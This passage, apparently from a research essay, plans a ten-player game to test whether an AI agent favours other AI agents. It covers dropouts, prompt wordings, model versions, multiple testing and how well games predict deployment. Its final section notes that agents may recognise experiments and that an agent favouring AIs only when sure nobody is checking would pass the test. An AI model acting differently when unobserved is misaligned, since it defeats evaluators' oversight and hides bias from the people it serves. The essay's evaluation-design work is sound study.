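People also drop out. Qian and colleagues recruited 824 people but had to discard a whole group whenever one member left, which reduced the sample to 748. If people left the ten-player worlds at the same rate, about 11 per cent of the worlds would fail, and the organiser would have to start 68 to finish 60.

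### Wordings, versions and registration

Results from a single prompt may also depend on its wording. Chen tried four wordings of the same rules, and a plain-prose version reduced GPT-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.8 points to about zero. In the nine stronger models, the effect persisted under every wording. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) describes dictator games run with several system prompts and several neutral rewordings of each task. The ten-player test can do the same by randomly assigning each world one of, say, six wordings. If the agent favours AIs under only one or two of them, something in those wordings is probably the cause.

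Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), two players took turns choosing whether to take most of a sum and end the game or to pass. Behaviour varied more between models than between versions of the game or prompts, and it changed suddenly between successive OpenAI models. The developer would have to rerun the test for every release and keep the old recordings so that results remain comparable.

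With this many conditions, some comparison will almost certainly look interesting by chance. Chen ran 1,115 tests on individual models. About 56 would have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold even if none of the effects were real, so Chen adjusted for the number of tests. The organiser should register one main comparison in advance, along with the rule for dropping worlds and the smallest gap that matters. If that gap is one point, the organiser can report the agent as impartial only if the data, after correction for imperfect belief in the labels, rule out a larger gap in either direction.

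### From games to deployment

The developer presumably cares about how the agent will treat customers and other companies' agents, not about points. Evidence from people suggests that an abstract game is a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.14 between behaviour in the games and behaviour outside the laboratory.

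Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) improved on this in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. Students played a dictator game, and days later they walked past a charity collector on campus. Giving in the standard game had a correlation of 0.21 with giving to the collector. The correlation was 0.65 for another group, who earned their money first and gave it face to face to a charity in the laboratory. But giving in this more realistic game hardly predicted whether students would look into volunteering (0.03), and neither did donating to the collector (0.02).

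If the agent will be choosing suppliers, the test should have it choose suppliers, some run by people and some by AI agents. Success on that test would be weak evidence of how it divides up work in an office.

The evidence on AI agents is thinner but similar. Abels and colleagues found that their models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own in 15 sets of one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Even in the final round, with no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the one-off choices predicted. When the models were told what to value, the weights estimated from two different games usually agreed better with each other than with the weights from the one-off choices. A statistical model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its instructions perfectly.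 The partners in all the games followed scripts, so the test conditions were still very different from deployment.

In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed past conversations using a new model and counted how often it misbehaved, to predict how often it would do so in actual use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at data from real use. The team's post *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports that where the rate of a problem changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts.

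A developer could look for favouritism by replaying real negotiations with the other side's label changed. Outside researchers mostly couldn't, because labs usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Showing that the ten-player test predicts anything would also require many models. Wang and Navarro-Martinez had about a hundred people for each game, but here each model counts as one observation. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.65 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.87.

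### Problems that no design removes

The agent may recognise the experiment. In the latest version of *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models read the instructions of published studies and identified the purpose of about 84 per cent of the studies on strategic games. Presenting the game as office work might lower that figure, but the organiser could never be sure that a particular agent had been fooled.

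An agent that favours AIs only when it is sure nobody is checking would pass every version of this test, and an agent that favours them very rarely would probably pass too. If none of 112 independent agents shows any favouritism, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent. At that rate, an agent that makes millions of decisions would favour AIs in many of them.

False labels also separate the agent's belief that its partner is an AI from the partner's actual behaviour. Outside the experiment, a partner that the agent believes is an AI usually is one, and writes and bargains like one. The organiser can measure the label effect and the behaviour effect separately, but their sum won't necessarily predict how the agent treats a real AI, because the agent may react differently to a machine-like style when it knows that a machine produced it. Comparing the six recorded versions would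 show whether this happens with those particular partners, but the result may not apply to new models, which will write differently and can't be recorded in advance.
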